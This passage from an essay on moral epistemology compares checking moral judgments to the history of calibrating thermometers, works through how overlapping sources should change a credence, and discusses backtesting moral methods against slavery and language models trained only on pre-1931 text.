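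A lack of doubt is also not evidence that people are right. Most people in the port of 1750 had no doubts about slavery, and they could have chosen a panel based on moral judgments that nobody they knew disputed.

### How people learned to distrust their hands

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how scientists made progress despite a similar circularity. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, you have to compare its volume with the true temperature. But you need a thermometer to measure that temperature, and you can't trust a mercury thermometer until you know how mercury expands.

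This was a practical problem for early thermometer makers. They could mark every thermometer 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but thermometers containing different liquids gave different readings in between. In a bath where a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read about 44 and one filled with water about 26. The makers had no established standard for checking which was right.

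People first judged temperature by touch. They trusted the first instruments, which had no numbers, because the liquid rose when things felt hotter. But if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the liquid in the tube doesn't move. People decided that their hands were wrong, even though they had trusted the instrument because it agreed with their hands. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators start with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They even corrected the fixed points, after finding that water doesn't always boil at the same temperature and that the temperature of the steam above it is steadier.

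In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without assuming anything about true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed when he varied details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This was a good reason not to use mercury as the standard, though it didn't prove that air thermometers were accurate.

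Regnault's test works better in ethics than one might expect. The twenty panels with different moderators and briefing papers are like thermometers made with different glass, and we can see that their verdicts disagree without knowing whether kidney sales are wrong. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, philosophers' choices depended on the wording. A philosopher who notices this in her own answers can conclude that one of them is mistaken before she knows which.

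Some moral judgments could also serve as fixed points. We would reject a panel that approved of torture for fun, just as we would reject a thermometer that read lower in boiling water than in ice. We would have to keep the fixed points open to correction, as scientists did with the boiling point, because a panel in 1750 might have included the right to own slaves among them.

However, passing Regnault's test proves less in ethics. A stuck thermometer always gives the same reading, and a panel that always endorses the current law would be just as consistent. Scientists can rule out a stuck thermometer by moving it from ice to steam. Anna and Ben could check that a panel responds to changes in a case, for instance by making the seller richer or the buyer less ill, but they may not agree on how much its verdict should change.

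Agreement between human panels is also harder to interpret than agreement between thermometers. If mercury, air and metal-bar thermometers give the same reading for a bath, the most plausible explanation is the bath's actual temperature, because each relies on a different material. When human panels agree, a bias that everyone shares could explain it just as well as the panels being right.

With moral claims, it is also harder to tell which details shouldn't matter. Nobody thought the thermometer's glass was part of the bath's heat. But if a panel of debtors accepts kidney sales and a panel of well-paid professionals rejects them, Anna may say the debtors understand what the money is worth, while Ben may say debt has distorted their judgment.

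Finally, better thermometers helped physicists discover laws about gases and helped engineers improve engines, and whether an engine runs doesn't depend on what anyone believes about temperature. The closest equivalent in ethics may be McGrath's evidence from how societies fare, which is much weaker.

### Four sources or one

Suppose all four substitutes support the conclusion that kidney sales are wrong, and each result is twice as likely if that conclusion is true as if it is false. How much someone who started with a credence of 0.5 should raise it depends heavily on how the results are related.

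| Relation between the four results | Combined ratio | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Two independent pairs, each repeating a single source | 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| All four repeat one body of opinion | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |

Confusing the top row with the bottom one is worse than ignoring the results altogether. If the right credence is two thirds and somebody announces 16/17, or about 0.94, her expected Brier score is

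2/3 × (1/17)² + 1/3 × (16/17)² ≈ 0.30.

She would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.22 by saying two thirds. In practice nobody would score her on kidney sales, so she wouldn't find out that she had been overconfident.

The four substitutes probably overlap a good deal. The people polled in 2076, the evaluator in a normative market and the citizens on a panel may all have grown up in one society and consulted the same chatbots. People in 2076 may also have read the panel's report and interviews with the sellers, so their opinion would partly repeat the other results. Counting it as separate evidence would be the same mistake the users make in the lock-in model. A futarchy's forecasts about facts are more independent because measurements settle them, but the same voters set the weight on fairness.

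Organizers could reduce the overlap by keeping the panel's verdict secret until after the poll, or by interviewing sellers in a country with no citizens on the panel. They would still have to guess how much overlap remained, though sources that never disagree probably have a lot in common.

The 2-to-1 ratio is also invented. Measuring it would require knowing how often each substitute has been right.

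### Would it have condemned slavery?

Traders backtest a strategy by running it on old prices. Researchers could test a moral method the same way, by giving it only what people knew in 1800 and checking whether it condemns slavery.

The history of slavery provides a version of this test for one method, deferring to experts. *Slavery's absence from histories of moral and political philosophy* (2024) reports that university courses in moral philosophy regularly discussed slavery from the sixteenth century until its abolition. The leading textbooks were deeply conservative about it, even by the standards of their time. A student who trusted them would have been further from today's view than many people who had never studied philosophy.

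Good arguments also had limited effect. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that white abolitionists' appeals to the Golden Rule or to equality before God settled very little in America, because slavery's defenders accepted those principles and denied that they ruled out slavery. She gives more credit to political struggle, including resistance by slaves. Abolition went differently in other countries, but the American case suggests that a debate in 1800 could have gone on for a long time without reaching the conclusion we now take for granted.

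A forecaster in 1800 could have extended an existing trend. Several northern American states had begun to end slavery, and France had abolished it in its colonies in 1794. She might well have predicted, correctly, that slavery would be gone from French and British territory by 1850. But Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, so a short-term forecast based on the same trend would have been wrong.

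Such results are hard to interpret because the timing of moral change depends on events. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Brown traces the British campaign of the late 1780s against the slave trade partly to the American Revolution and its aftermath. If he is right, a forecaster in 1770 might have missed the campaign because she didn't foresee a war. Her failure would show little about whether later moral opinion is worth forecasting.

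A method that condemned everything would also pass the slavery test, so the list of cases has to include some innocent practices. Suppose researchers collect 20 practices that people argued about in 1800. Nearly everyone now condemns 12 of them, such as slavery and hanging people for homosexual acts. Nearly everyone now accepts the other eight, such as vaccination and lending money at interest. If the method condemns nine of the 12 and two of the eight, it is

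(9/12) / (2/8) = 3

times as likely to condemn a practice that we think is wrong as one that we think is fine. This looks like the missing ratio for the independence example, and a longer list would make it more precise.

But the test measures agreement with people living now. If we are mistaken about three of the 20 practices, a perfect judge would disagree with us on those three and score lower than a method that copied our mistakes. The famous cases also tend to resemble each other. A rule of siding with whoever demands more freedom would give the right answer on slavery, votes for women and gay rights without any careful thought. A fair list should therefore include reforms that educated people favored and later regretted, such as the forced sterilization of people considered unfit, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1927.

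Researchers can also test these methods only on cases that are now settled, since they couldn't agree on how to mark the others. Kidney sales aren't settled, and a method that works on easy cases may fail on hard ones. Chang gives an example of this danger from the history of thermometers. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and used the results to extend the Fahrenheit scale to higher temperatures. His scale put the melting point of cast iron at almost 18,000 °F, when the true figure is a little over 2,000 °F. Others discovered the error when several different ways of measuring the same high temperatures gave much lower figures that roughly agreed.

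A bad result is easier to use. If a method yields the answer that slavery is acceptable when given the knowledge of 1800, anyone who is sure that slavery was wrong has good reason to distrust the method. This inference relies on a moral judgment, but one that Anna and Ben share, so they can use it to reject a method before applying it to kidney sales.

### A model that stops in 1930

The people running a backtest know how history turned out and can't forget it. Asking a modern chatbot to play someone from the past doesn't solve this, because it was trained on the same history. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a current model didn't write consistently in the style of a period even when they gave it examples. Further training on historical text produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but human readers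 could still tell them from authentic text.

A cleaner approach is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposes backtesting such models on forecasts and inventions, though he doesn't propose a test of moral methods. Researchers could test whether a model trained on text up to 2019 can predict how the pandemic would develop, and whether one trained on text up to 1600 can arrive at Newton's laws.

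In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a language model they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. It was the largest model of this kind they knew of in April 2026. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on text from the web. In a test on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, Talkie predicted the wording less well for events after 1930, which suggests that its training data mostly excludes later text.

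It doesn't hold completely. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, because documents with wrong dates or later footnotes can get past the filters. Levine and colleagues also used two versions of the chatbot Claude to teach Talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI makes its behavior less true to the period. This matters more for a moral test than for most others, because a leaked fact about Germany is easy to spot, but a slightly modern attitude toward women's work could be mistaken for the model's own insight. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* objects that the announcement claims predictive ability without giving other researchers the evidence they would need to reproduce the experiment.

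Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, set out four conditions for drawing valid conclusions from experiments in which people interact with such a model. Researchers must say which texts the model learned from and whom those texts represent. They must check that no later information gets into any part of the system, including its filters and instructions. They must decide in advance how they will phrase questions and select answers, since those choices can create the contrast they hope to find. And they need a suitable comparison, because an old model differs from a current one in size, style and ability as well as cutoff date.

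Their own experiment concerned the common belief that people used to be more moral. They asked 240 people in the United States and Britain to rate, from 1 to 7, how much people value kindness and honesty today and how much they did about 100 years ago. Participants then chatted with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its views on topics such as contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage.

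Before the conversation, participants in the Talkie group rated people today 0.80 points below people a century ago, and afterward the gap had disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 group, the gap hardly changed, going from 0.61 to 0.54. The Talkie group's gap closed because participants rated the past lower, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to say they had reconsidered their own values. The experiment shows that talking to Talkie can change how people see the past, but Yakura and colleagues didn't test whether it can help people discover what is right.

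They also compared Talkie's positions on eight questions with the oldest available polls and found that five matched. This is a weak check because the polls were all taken after 1930, as Gallup had not started asking such questions before then. Even a perfect match would only have shown that the model reproduces what people thought.

A moral backtest would have to apply a method to the model instead of asking for its opinion. For example, researchers could ask Talkie whether the state may sterilize people it considers unfit, present objections published before 1931 and chosen by opponents of sterilization, and record whether the answer changed and whether the change lasted. They would repeat this with practices that were controversial then and are accepted now, such as a married woman taking a paid job, and run the same tests on the modern twin for comparison. If Talkie's answers supported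 sterilization more firmly after long reflection, that would be evidence against the method, though perhaps weak evidence. Talkie is far less capable than current models and has trouble staying coherent in long conversations, so the result might reflect that incoherence instead of a flaw in the method.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind. *ProgressGym*, by Qiu and colleagues, is perhaps the closest attempt, but the models it uses to represent past centuries were all adapted from a modern model.

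Talkie can't be used for the slavery test, because the writers of its sources had long since condemned slavery by 1930. A model for 1800 would have to learn from far less text, most of it by people with the education and money to publish. A few former slaves did publish, among them Olaudah Equiano, whose autobiography appeared in 1789. But the text would include much more by merchants, clergymen and planters, and almost nothing of what most slaves would have said about slavery.
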